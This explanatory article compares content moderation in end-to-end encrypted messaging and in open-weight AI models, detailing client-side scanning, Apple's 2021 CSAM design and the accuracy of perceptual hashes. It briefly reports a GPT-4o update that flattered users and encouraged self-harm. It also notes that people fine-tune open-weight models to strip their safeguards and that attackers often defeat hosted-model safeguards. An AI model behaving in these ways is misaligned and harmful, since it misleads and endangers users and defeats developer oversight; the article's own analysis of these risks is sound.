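# Preventing misuse without an intermediary: end-to-end encrypted messaging and open-weight AI models

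## Why does moderation need an intermediary, and what removes it?

Content moderation means deciding what people may post, send or generate through an online service, and enforcing those decisions. The companies that run the services do most of it. They act as intermediaries, which means they stand between a user and a message, or between a user and an AI model, and can see what passes and stop it. Two technologies take companies out of that position. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read them. Open-weight release means publishing an AI model as files that anyone can download and run on their own computer without going through the developer. Both technologies have large legitimate uses, but they also make abuse harder to find or stop.

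*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a study for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, divides moderation into six phases: defining the rules, detecting possible violations, evaluating them, enforcing the rules, hearing appeals and educating users. Four steps are enough to compare encrypted messaging with open-weight models: an intermediary sees content, blocks it, acts against the account responsible, and corrects its rules afterwards.

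### An abusive image on an ordinary platform

If someone uploads a photograph of child sexual abuse that has circulated before to a social network without end-to-end encryption, the platform may be able to recognise it by checking its hash, a short fingerprint of the image, against a shared list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, maintains one such list, and its analysts review each picture at least three times before adding its hash. Perceptual hashes are the most useful kind here because they stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

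When the upload arrives, the platform's server computes the picture's hash and looks for it on the list. It can do this only because it holds the picture in readable form. Running the check on the server also keeps the list from users, who could use it to learn what the system would miss. If the hashes match, the platform can refuse to publish the picture and close the account. US law also requires it to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports on to the police. That duty covers only material a company becomes aware of, and searching for it is voluntary.

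A new photograph has no hash on the list, so the platform needs some other way to notice it, such as a user's complaint. Once analysts have confirmed what it is, they can add its hash, and participating platforms can catch later copies. Platforms can also correct mistaken removals. According to figures cited by Kamara and colleagues, Facebook removed 4.8 billion pieces of content over two quarters of 2019, users appealed against fewer than 1% of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items.

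The reporting system depends heavily on companies being able to look at what users send. Of the roughly 21.3 million reports that reached the CyberTipline in 2025, the public sent 170,193, less than 1%. Companies sent the rest, and just five of them accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. A gap in EU law came close to testing this dependence. From December 2020, EU privacy law barred messaging services from voluntarily searching for CSAM, until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% in the interval. That figure measures what companies found and passed on, not how much abuse took place. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU brought it back until 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported.

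### A harmful request to a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users send requests to a server, which returns the answers. Users never have a copy of the model, so the developer can intervene at several points.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these points in some detail. The company trains its model, Claude, to decline some requests outright. It also runs classifiers during conversations, which are models used only to detect a particular kind of violation. If a classifier flags an attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Anthropic also hash-matches images that users upload to its own products, as a social network does.

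Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may also act on the account by warning the user, slowing or limiting their access, or ending it. Staff also look across many conversations at once, because some abuse is visible only in aggregate. For example, thousands of requests for short political comments from linked accounts may be an influence campaign, even if each request looks harmless on its own. Staff use what they learn to improve the safeguards. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance, Anthropic concluded that the tool could make spam easier to produce, so before launch it added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

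OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and OpenAI banned the account. But the same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI learned a good deal about the wider effort because the user kept pasting documents into a service that the company could inspect. That effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI cannot block the use of those local models by banning accounts.

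Refusals can also be partial. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked the model to design a system for monitoring public opinion online. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

None of this makes a hosted model secure. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore layer safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that one failure matters less. A fair assessment of an open-weight model compares it with a hosted model that has these imperfect layers, and considers how many of them remain once the weights are published.

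### What end-to-end encryption takes away

Most internet services already encrypt traffic in transit. A phone encrypts a message, the company's server decrypts it, and the server encrypts it again for the recipient. This prevents outsiders on the network from reading the message, but the company can still read it because its server holds the keys.

End-to-end encryption keeps the keys on the users' devices. Business Standard's *Soon, Instagram will stop supporting end-to-end encrypted DMs* summarises Meta's account, in which each device in a conversation has its own keys. The sender's device locks the message, and only a device with a key to that conversation can unlock it. Meta's servers still carry the locked message between devices.

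Public-key cryptography lets two phones agree on a key without sending it, so the company carrying their messages cannot copy it on the way. In a simple version, each phone picks a secret number, computes a second number from it, and sends only the second. Each phone then combines its own secret with the number it received, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers cannot feasibly work out the key. Muffett (2022), in *A Civil Society Glossary and Primer for End-to-End Encryption Policy in 2022*, remarks that two people who knew enough mathematics could set up such a conversation by shouting across a pub. Modern messaging apps repeat the exchange often, sometimes with every reply, which limits what a thief can read with one stolen key.

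Scheffler and Mayer (2023) give a stricter, formal definition in *SoK*, their survey of research on moderating encrypted services. The operator of the channel must be unable to tell the content from random data (confidentiality), the recipient must be able to detect any alteration (integrity), and the two ends must be able to confirm each other's identity (authentication). Confidentiality defeats ordinary hash matching because the server can only compute a fingerprint of what looks like random data, and that fingerprint matches nothing on the list.

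Facebook began to introduce end-to-end encryption in Messenger in December 2023. The NZ Herald reported that incidents reported by companies to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, and that Facebook accounted for the largest drop. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the "likeliest factor". It had also changed how companies group related reports, but it undid the grouping before comparing the years, so grouping alone does not explain the fall. The attribution to encryption is still NCMEC's judgement about a before-and-after comparison, and NCMEC campaigns on the issue.

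A messaging company that cannot read messages still has ways to moderate. It usually knows who sends messages to whom and when, and this metadata can expose a spammer who contacts thousands of strangers. It can also close accounts, and when a recipient reports an abusive message, the company receives a readable copy. Kamara and colleagues judge user reports and metadata analysis to be the methods most likely to preserve encryption's guarantees. But reports require someone in the conversation to object, and two people who willingly trade abusive images have no reason to report each other.

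The company also writes the app and can change it later. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026) reported that Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption in 2023 and removed it on 8 May 2026. This decision by Meta, Instagram's owner, restored the intermediary's access to the content of direct messages across the whole service. Meta said that few people had switched the feature on. The Global Encryption Coalition, a group of organisations that defend encryption, replied that low uptake of an optional feature is a reason to make it the default.

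### What publishing the weights takes away

An AI model consists mostly of weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time over enormous amounts of data. To run the model, a computer uses the weights to calculate a response to the user's input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and sufficiently powerful hardware can do this without connecting to the developer or even to the internet.

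Anyone who has the file can also change it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less than the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a business that downloads the model can use it to make a customer-service assistant. The same technique can undo the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Changes that weaken a model's safeguards, whether on purpose or by accident, are called tampering.

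The developer therefore loses most of the layers described above when it publishes the model. It can release a classifier alongside the model, but users can run the model without the classifier. The developer sees no requests, so it cannot search them for patterns, and it has no accounts to suspend. A cloud company that runs the published model for paying customers becomes an intermediary for those customers, but anyone who dislikes its rules can download the model instead.

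Releasing a model's weights also removes the developer's ability to recall it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model or publish a better one, but existing copies still work and their owners can keep sharing them.

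| Function | Ordinary platform or hosted model | End-to-end encrypted messenger | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing content | Yes | Only what a participant reports | No |
| Blocking content | Yes | Not by reading it in transit; limits on forwarding or bulk sending remain | Only through what the model itself refuses or does not know |
| Acting against an account | Yes | Yes, using metadata and reports | No account exists |
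| Correcting later | Yes, for all users | Yes, through app updates | Only in new versions; old copies remain |

The two technologies differ most in the last row. Meta could reverse its choice on Instagram after three years, but a developer that publishes weights has to get its safeguards right before release. A harmful answer is also unlikely to be reported, because usually the only person who reads it is the one who asked for it.

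### Why people want both technologies

Muffett explains the appeal of end-to-end encryption by comparing it to walking into a field with someone, looking around, and talking privately. Encryption restores that option to people who are far apart. It protects them from criminals who break into a company's servers, from dishonest employees and, as Scheffler and Mayer add, from spying by the platform itself. Journalists, activists, government officials and businesses depend on it.

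Police forces and child-safety groups object that a company that cannot read messages cannot produce them, even with a warrant. TikTok declined to introduce end-to-end encryption for direct messages in early 2026 for a similar reason. According to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* (2026), TikTok argued that the technology could make users less safe by limiting the detection of harmful activity.

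Open weights appeal first to researchers, who can examine and alter a model's internal workings instead of only sending it questions. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a system close to the most advanced. They also list wider access and less concentration of power among the benefits. Users gain local control as well. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model or quietly change it. Both the benefits and the risks grow as the models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025.

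People want both technologies largely because no company sits in the middle, so putting one back would remove much of their appeal. The main proposals try to do the company's moderation work without making it an intermediary again, which leaves the safeguard in the possession of the person it is supposed to restrain. For messages, the safeguard is client-side scanning, a check on the user's own device before the app encrypts a message or after it decrypts one. For models, it is a limit built into the weights, either refusals that survive tampering or the absence of dangerous knowledge, which the developer has removed or never let the model learn.

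## How does client-side scanning work?

Client-side scanning moves the platform's check from the server to the user's own device. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a critical report by fourteen security researchers, compares the two arrangements step by step and finds them very similar. In both, a provider chooses a way of recognising forbidden content, and a child-safety organisation supplies a list of hashes, or fingerprints. For client-side scanning, the provider then has to send the list and at least part of the matching software to every user's device in an update. The device computes a fingerprint of each picture and checks whether it is close enough to one on the list to count as a match. If it is, the software warns the user, blocks the message or reports it. A reported match will probably go through a second automated check on a server, and perhaps a human reviewer,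 before it reaches the police.

Scanning on the phone has drawbacks for the provider. A phone has far less computing power than a data centre, and it holds only one person's messages, so the software cannot compare millions of accounts the way a spam filter does. The phone's owner can also reverse-engineer the software, so much of the engineering described below is meant to hide the list it checks messages against.

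### Fingerprints and distances

A perceptual hash discards most of the detail in a picture and records broad features that survive ordinary editing. The hashes that programmers use to check whether a file has changed can't match an edited picture to the original, because altering a single bit of the input produces an entirely different hash (Chen, Gan and Yu, 2024, *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*).

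Facebook's PDQ software, for example, shrinks and smooths a picture into a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values. It then describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 broad ones. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0, which gives a fingerprint of 256 bits. Resizing a photograph or saving it at lower quality hardly affects the broad patterns, so only a few bits change.

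The software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. The fingerprints below are invented and have 16 bits each to keep them readable.

| Image | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 1110 0001 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 1011 0010 1100 | 9 |

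Someone has to set a limit on how many bits can differ between two fingerprints that count as a match. With a limit of three bits, the resized copy matches and the unrelated photo does not. A limit of one would miss the copy, and a limit of nine would match the unrelated photo as well. Fingerprints of unrelated pictures differ in about half of their bits on average, but some pairs differ in fewer by chance, so raising the limit produces more false matches. Chen and colleagues call matching altered copies "robustness" and telling unrelated pictures apart "discrimination", and note that improving one generally worsens the other.

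Two images usually count as a match under PDQ if their 256-bit hashes differ by at most 31 bits. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a much looser threshold in its experiments, equivalent to about 83 bits, and accepted a false positive rate of 1%. Knowing which hash function a scanning system uses is therefore of little help in judging its accuracy without also knowing the distance threshold.

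### New pictures and conversations

To detect a forbidden picture that is not yet on any list, a provider needs a classifier trained on both forbidden and innocent images. The classifier scores how likely each picture is to be forbidden, and the provider chooses the score at which the software acts. This score is an estimate about a picture no analyst has seen, whereas a hash match is evidence that a file shows a particular picture analysts have already judged illegal.

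Classifiers are also slower than list matching and tend to make more mistakes. In the research that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, classifiers typically took between half a second and ten seconds per item, while list matching took between a millisecond and two seconds. Abelson and colleagues warn that once a classifier is on millions of phones, an adversary may be able to copy it or even recover some of its training data. Developers have pursued classifiers anyway because finding new material matters so much. Four of the five entries in the UK government's Safety Tech Challenge, a competition for ways to detect CSAM on encrypted services, ran a classifier on the user's device.

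Grooming may involve no illegal images until late in the process. An adult gets to know a child online, persuades them to meet or to send explicit images, and may then use the images for blackmail. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) count grooming as one of seven kinds of harm and argue that the debate has focused too much on another, offenders sharing known images. Both were senior technical officials in British intelligence, but they did not write on the government's behalf.

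The simplest way to search text is to look for keywords. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU police agency Europol uses a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns in several languages. They expect that phones programmed to report anyone who used enough of these words would report many hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Grooming is harder to detect, because the individual words can be ordinary and the danger lies in where the conversation is heading. Levy and Robinson suggest running a language model on the child's device to detect this. If the model classifies a conversation as risky, the app warns the child and encourages them to report it to a human moderator. They acknowledge that a mistaken warning could harm the child's relationship with the other person, and say this needs more research.

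### Apple's 2021 design: matching without seeing

In August 2021 Apple announced a system, later abandoned, for finding photos that matched a list of known CSAM. It is still the most fully documented design for scanning on the device and reporting what it finds. The system would have scanned photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, but not messages, so a user who turned iCloud Photos off would have had no pictures scanned. Scheffler and Mayer point out that using the same method on an end-to-end encrypted service would amount to an exception to the encryption for any content that matched the list.

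Apple wanted to identify accounts that held collections of known CSAM without learning anything about anyone's other photos. Users were not supposed to find out which images were on the list of known CSAM or whether any of their own photos matched it.

The fingerprints came from NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple had trained to produce similar numbers for altered versions of the same picture. The network reduces a picture to 128 numbers, and a further calculation turns these into a 96-bit hash, which serves as the fingerprint. As *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* notes, Apple's system looked only for identical hashes. It did not measure the distance between them, so all the tolerance for editing had to come from the network, which was meant to give a photograph and its cropped or black-and-white copy the same hash. Exact matching suited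 the cryptography, because the phone used the hash to look up an entry in a table, and one wrong bit would have led it to the wrong entry.

In its security review of the system, Apple (2021) said it would build the list from hashes supplied by child-safety organisations, because it could not legally hold the abuse images itself. It would keep only hashes submitted by at least two organisations in countries with different governments. It would then disguise the hashes and include them in the operating system, using the same file for every user worldwide.

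The matching relied on private set intersection, a family of methods that let two parties find which items their lists share without revealing the rest to each other. *The Private Set Intersection PSI Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains the mathematics, which builds on the same kind of one-way calculation as the key exchange in a messaging app.

Apple chooses a secret number, α. It converts each listed hash into a point *H* on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working backwards to find the number is infeasible. It stores the product α*H* in the table, at a position that depends on the hash. It also gives every phone the value α*G*, where *G* is a fixed, public point. Without α, the entries look like random points, so a user who extracts the table from a phone cannot recover the listed hashes.

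When a photo is about to be uploaded, the phone computes its NeuralHash, converts it to a point *H* and fetches the table entry *P* from the matching position. (Each hash has two possible positions, and the phone goes through the same steps for both.) If the photo is on the list, one of the entries equals α*H*. Nobody can tell from the phone whether it does. The phone then picks two new random numbers, β and γ, and calculates:

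*Q* = β*H* + γ*G*

*S* = β*P* + γ(α*G*)

The device uses *S* to make an encryption key and encrypts a small package of data with it. It then sends this package, which Apple calls a safety voucher, to Apple along with *Q*. Apple's server multiplies *Q* by α. If the photo was on the list, then *P* = α*H*, so *S* = α(β*H* + γ*G*) = α*Q*, and Apple has the number it needs to make the key. If the photo was not on the list, *S* has no useful relation to α*Q*, so Apple cannot decrypt the voucher. Because β and γ are random, Apple cannot learn anything about the photo from *Q*.

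In *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, which Apple published, Pinkas (2021) calculated that this procedure would almost never report a match for a hash missing from the list. Any realistic errors would come one step earlier, when two different pictures had the same NeuralHash. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Bellare, a second outside cryptographer, agreed that photos outside the list would remain invisible to the system. Both findings would hold, and the cryptography would work equally well, if the list contained something else.

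### Apple's 2021 design: the threshold and the review

Apple would have needed more than one match to see a picture. Each voucher had two layers of encryption. The matching procedure opened the outer layer, but an inner layer still protected the voucher's contents, the NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone encrypted the inner layer with its own key, which Apple could reconstruct only after enough matches.

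Apple used threshold secret sharing for this. The method splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, the threshold, will recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing. With a threshold of two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be a point on that line. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at every step, two of the shares are (1, 10) and (2, 13). A person who has only (1, 10) can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so the secret could still be anything. With both points, only one line fits, and it crosses the axis at 7. A curve that takes more points to determine gives a higher threshold. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten.

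In Apple's system, the outer layer of each voucher protected one share of the account's inner key. Each match released one share. Once Apple had enough shares, it could recover the key and open all the matching vouchers, but not the others.

Apple could still have counted how many outer layers had opened, so the phone sent some synthetic vouchers at random, which opened like real matches but contained meaningless shares. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts with a threshold of 30, Apple might see 95 apparent matches on an account, of which 25 were real and 70 synthetic. Apple could not recover the key or tell how many matches were real, or which ones. A decoding procedure would separate the real shares from the meaningless ones only when the number of real matches passed the threshold.

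Apple's servers would then compare the low-resolution copies with the known material again, using a different perceptual hash. This was meant to catch innocent pictures that somebody had altered to produce a false NeuralHash match. Pictures that matched again would go to Apple's reviewers, who would check whether they showed child sexual abuse. If they did, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user could appeal. Photos that matched the list would still upload like any others.

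### Why the threshold was 30

Apple promised to set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion, and expected to start with a threshold of 30 images. Its technology summary gives the same figure as a rate per year. To arrive at 30, Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one innocent photo in a million. In Apple's own test, it had produced 3 false matches among 100 million photos. The assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one, a large margin but smaller than the "two orders of magnitude" Apple claimed.

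An invented example shows how much work the threshold does. Suppose an account holds 20,000 innocent photos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02, so fifty such accounts would have about one false match between them. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely, the chance of exactly *k* false matches is close to

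0.02ᵏ × e⁻⁰·⁰² ÷ *k*!

For *k* = 30 this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which is effectively zero. A threshold of six would meet Apple's target for this account. Apple chose a higher threshold partly because it did the calculation for a photo library larger than any that existed. On the same assumptions, a threshold of 30 would miss the target only once a library reached between five and six million photos.

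These tiny numbers come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is only valid if the errors are independent. In real photo libraries they may not be, because people take many pictures of the same child in the same room, often several within a second, and NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same hash. If one picture falsely matches, similar ones may well match too. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, made the related criticism that Apple had published almost nothing about its test photos and that a general-purpose hash does not necessarily treat every kind of image alike.

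Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 20,000 photos consist of about 667 bursts of 30 near-identical pictures, and that the pictures in a burst either all match or all fail to match, with each match counted separately. The expected number of false matches is still 0.02, but a single falsely matching burst is now enough to reach 30. The chance of that is about 667 in a million, or one in 1,500. Real bursts would not behave so uniformly, so the true risk lies somewhere between this figure and the vanishingly small one for independent errors. Assuming a worse error rate for each photo, as Apple did, does not solve the problem. The second hash and the human reviewers would have to catch such cases, which makes them much more important than the one-in-a-trillion figure suggests.

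A system that acts on a single match has no such protection. In the same example, about 20,000 people in every million would have at least one false match. Even at the error rate Apple measured, about 600 in every million would. Whether those people were harmed would depend on what happened after the match.

There are still reasons to act on a single match. Under Apple's design, someone with 20 known abuse images would have gone unnoticed. A threshold is also poorly suited to detecting grooming, because waiting for thirty alarming conversations would mean intervening too late.

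### Warnings that stay on the device

Apple announced a different kind of scanning on the same day. Its Communication Safety feature was for children's accounts, and parents had to turn it on. A classifier on the child's device checked incoming and outgoing pictures in the Messages app for sexually explicit content. If the classifier flagged an incoming picture, the app blurred it, offered the child help and asked whether they really wanted to look. The classifier did not compare pictures with a list of known CSAM, and Apple received no information about the results.

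Under the original plan, the app could alert the parents of a child under 13 who went past two warnings, provided the parents had signed up for alerts and the second warning had told the child about them. Apple left these alerts out of the version it released. Scheffler and Mayer class Communication Safety as having full client privacy, meaning that neither the service nor any other third party learns more than it would under ordinary end-to-end encryption. Apple's CSAM system would have had only partial client privacy.

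Mistakes matter much less when nothing leaves the device. If the classifier wrongly flags a holiday photo, the child sees an unnecessary warning and can open the picture anyway. Designers can therefore use a less accurate detector than they would for reports to the police. Excluding tools for monitoring company networks, Scheffler and Mayer found that 88% of the designs they could classify had full client privacy, meaning that results stayed on the device. But of the eight proposals aimed mainly at child safety, only two kept everything private, while two disclosed matches and four left the choice open.

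If an app warned users whenever a picture matched a known abuse image, an offender could test pictures to learn which were on the list, or edit a picture until the warning stopped. Apple's system therefore kept the result of each match from the user. Warnings don't create this problem when the list doesn't need to be secret. Scheffler and Mayer cite a 2020 proposal for WhatsApp that would have used perceptual hashes to recognise misinformation without telling the company who had received it.

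Researchers disagree about how much safer warnings are than automatic reports. Levy and Robinson think their grooming detector would avoid many of the weaknesses of other kinds of scanning, because people can test the model and moderators see a conversation only if the user reports it. Abelson and colleagues say their objections apply no matter whom the software notifies. Levy and Robinson's view is more convincing on mistakes, since a false warning exposes nobody's messages, but less convincing on future uses, because software that can already recognise a type of picture needs only an update to start reporting it.

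The larger limitation is that warnings, like user reports, depend on the user's cooperation. A warning can help a child who has received an unwanted picture or is under pressure to send one, but an adult deliberately exchanging abuse images will dismiss it.

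## How accurate is scanning, and who can avoid it?

Officials who defend automatic detection have often relied on a very low false positive rate for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, which more than 150 organisations use. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) put the rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found that the report did not explain how he had arrived at it. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had included the same figure in a list of requirements in 2008, a year before PhotoDNA appeared, so it may have begun as a target. The list also required the software to recognise at least 99% of the images it was meant to detect.

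### Tests on ordinary photographs

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from a public collection, and on an equally large set of pictures without people. They had asked organisations that hold CSAM for a way to test on the real material, but received no positive response. They looked for matches within each set and judged whether the matching pictures were alike. The faces included at least 4,629 known duplicates or near-duplicates, which should have matched.

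Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's distance limit, so the researchers tried two recommended in earlier research, 150 and 175. They also blurred some of the photographs, because offenders may blur faces to hide who they are.

| Software and pictures | False matches found | Share of pictures falsely matched | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, clear faces | 12 | 0.01% | 64.7% |
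| NeuralHash, heavily blurred | 270 | 0.29% | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, limit of 150, clear faces | 1 | 0.001% | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, limit of 175, clear faces | 32 | 0.03% | 17.8% |

Neither program produced a false match among the pictures without people. Faces are harder because their fingerprints tend to be similar. Each of NeuralHash's 96 bits should be a 1 about half the time, but for clear faces, 30 of them were a 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of bits were correlated. An ideal 96-bit hash would process roughly 280 trillion pictures before two different ones matched by accident, but with the celebrity faces it took about 70,000. This supports Open Privacy's objection to Apple's own test, that a hash may be much less accurate for some kinds of picture than for others. Preneel has campaigned against the EU's scanning proposal, but Apple told the two researchers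 that it had reproduced all of their results.

Scanning probably misses fewer copies than these results suggest. The near-duplicates included separate photographs of the same person in a very close pose, but a hash list is meant to catch copies of one photograph. The researchers also counted only identical NeuralHashes as matches, although they read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too, which would mean fewer misses and more false alarms. Still, PhotoDNA missed about a fifth of the near-duplicates at limits where earlier studies had reported that it missed fewer than 1%.

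The false matches were counted across pairs of photos, but a scanning system compares each photo with a list of illegal images, so the counts must be converted to a rate per photo. A set of 202,599 pictures contains about 20.5 billion pairs, and PhotoDNA wrongly matched one of them at the stricter limit. That is surprisingly close to one in 50 billion, given that a single error is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the list has 10 million entries, a little fewer than NCMEC shares, each photo has 10 million chances to match by accident, and the rate per photo rises to about one in 2,000, or 0.05%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate 0.05% for PhotoDNA with 10 million hashes, and 0.55% for NeuralHash. They extrapolate to 100 million hashes, where NeuralHash's rate passes 5%. That rate would apply only to a list of that length, because scanning more photos against the same list does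 not raise the rate per photo.

These estimates assume that the photos on people's phones resemble the listed images as closely as one celebrity portrait resembles another. Most photos don't, so 0.05% is probably too pessimistic for PhotoDNA. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos and found 3 false matches. The two estimates for NeuralHash differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and outsiders cannot narrow the gap without access to a real list and a realistic sample of private photos.

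None of these tests used pictures altered to fool the software. Other researchers, whose work Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel review, have made small changes to innocent pictures that caused NeuralHash to match them with something else. People can also alter a listed picture so that it no longer matches. How easily they can do this depends on what they know about the software. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports "notable robustness" in PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash when attackers could not see the software's inner workings. That condition fits a check on a company's server reasonably well, but it fits client-side scanning less well because the software is on the user's own phone.

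### When almost every picture is innocent

Even a small error rate matters when a scanner checks very many innocent images. Suppose, for illustration, that people send one billion images a day and one in 100,000 is illegal, which makes 10,000 illegal images. A scanner that detects 90% of them correctly flags 9,000. How many innocent images it also flags depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
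|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| One in a million | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 90% |

The scanner in the first row correctly clears 99.9% of innocent pictures, yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. The estimated false-positive rates for matching known images span most of the range between these rows. At a rate of 0.05%, PhotoDNA would wrongly flag about 500,000 pictures a day. At the rate of one in a million that Apple assumed for NeuralHash, about 1,000 pictures a day would be wrongly flagged.

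A large company might be able to review a million false flags a day. A reviewer who spent half a minute on each could check about 960 in an eight-hour day, so the job would take roughly a thousand people, and Abelson and colleagues put Facebook's moderation staff at 15,000. The greater harm is that strangers would look at a million private pictures every day on a service that had promised nobody could see them.

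Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* distinguishes who is scanned from what the scanner looks for. Who is scanned determines how common illegal material is among the images checked. If investigators scanned only suspects, and one in 100 of their images was illegal, a scanner with the poor 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 900 of every 100,000 images correctly and about 99 wrongly. Scanning only suspects would therefore give roughly as good a result as the second row of the table without any improvement in the software, but it would miss everyone who was not yet a suspect.

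The second question matters because measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answers. For a known image, a reviewer can compare two pictures and see whether they are the same. For a new image, a reviewer has to judge whether it is sexual and whether the person in it is under 18, and competent reviewers may disagree. Grooming is even harder to judge because the answer may depend on what an adult intends.

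A classifier can also cause harm when it identifies a picture correctly. Levy and Robinson include the voluntary exchange of nude pictures between two young people among their seven kinds of case. They say the response has to be very different from the response to an abuser, even though the pictures are illegal. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), in *Commissioner Johannson countered privacy concerns with more straw men*, expect such teenagers to be at high risk of getting caught up in a search for new material. Hash matching largely avoids this problem, although a match doesn't show why someone sent the picture.

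### What scanning has produced so far

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter from scientists, draws on companies' years of experience scanning unencrypted content. The Centre says critics predicted that PhotoDNA would produce a flood of false accusations, but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". It compares scanning with speed cameras and airport scanners, which also make mistakes, and argues that institutions can build procedures to keep mistakes from harming innocent people.

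This is good evidence against the most pessimistic extrapolations from celebrity portraits. If one photo in 200 produced a false match on a large platform, somebody would have noticed. It is weaker evidence that errors are rare, because the mistakes a company's reviewers catch never become public. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false positive rate of 0.12% that Meta reported for 2024, after appeals, and consider it in line with their estimates. Meta's figure may not be comparable with theirs, because an error rate calculated after appeals sounds like a share of the content Meta acted on. If so, almost all of Meta's flags were correct, though some wrongly flagged users may not have appealed. The researchers add that Meta needs human reviewers, an appeals process and temporary storage of wrongly flagged material to achieve this rate, and that mistaken flags have already had severe consequences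 for some people.

The EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning require the Commission to report on how they work, which should have produced better data. Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the rules, sharply criticises the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). His *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission as finding that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, and criticises its inability to link scanning to convictions. The lack of data does not show that scanning fails, but it means that after several years of operation, nobody can tell from the official figures how much abuse the system uncovers for each innocent person it exposes.

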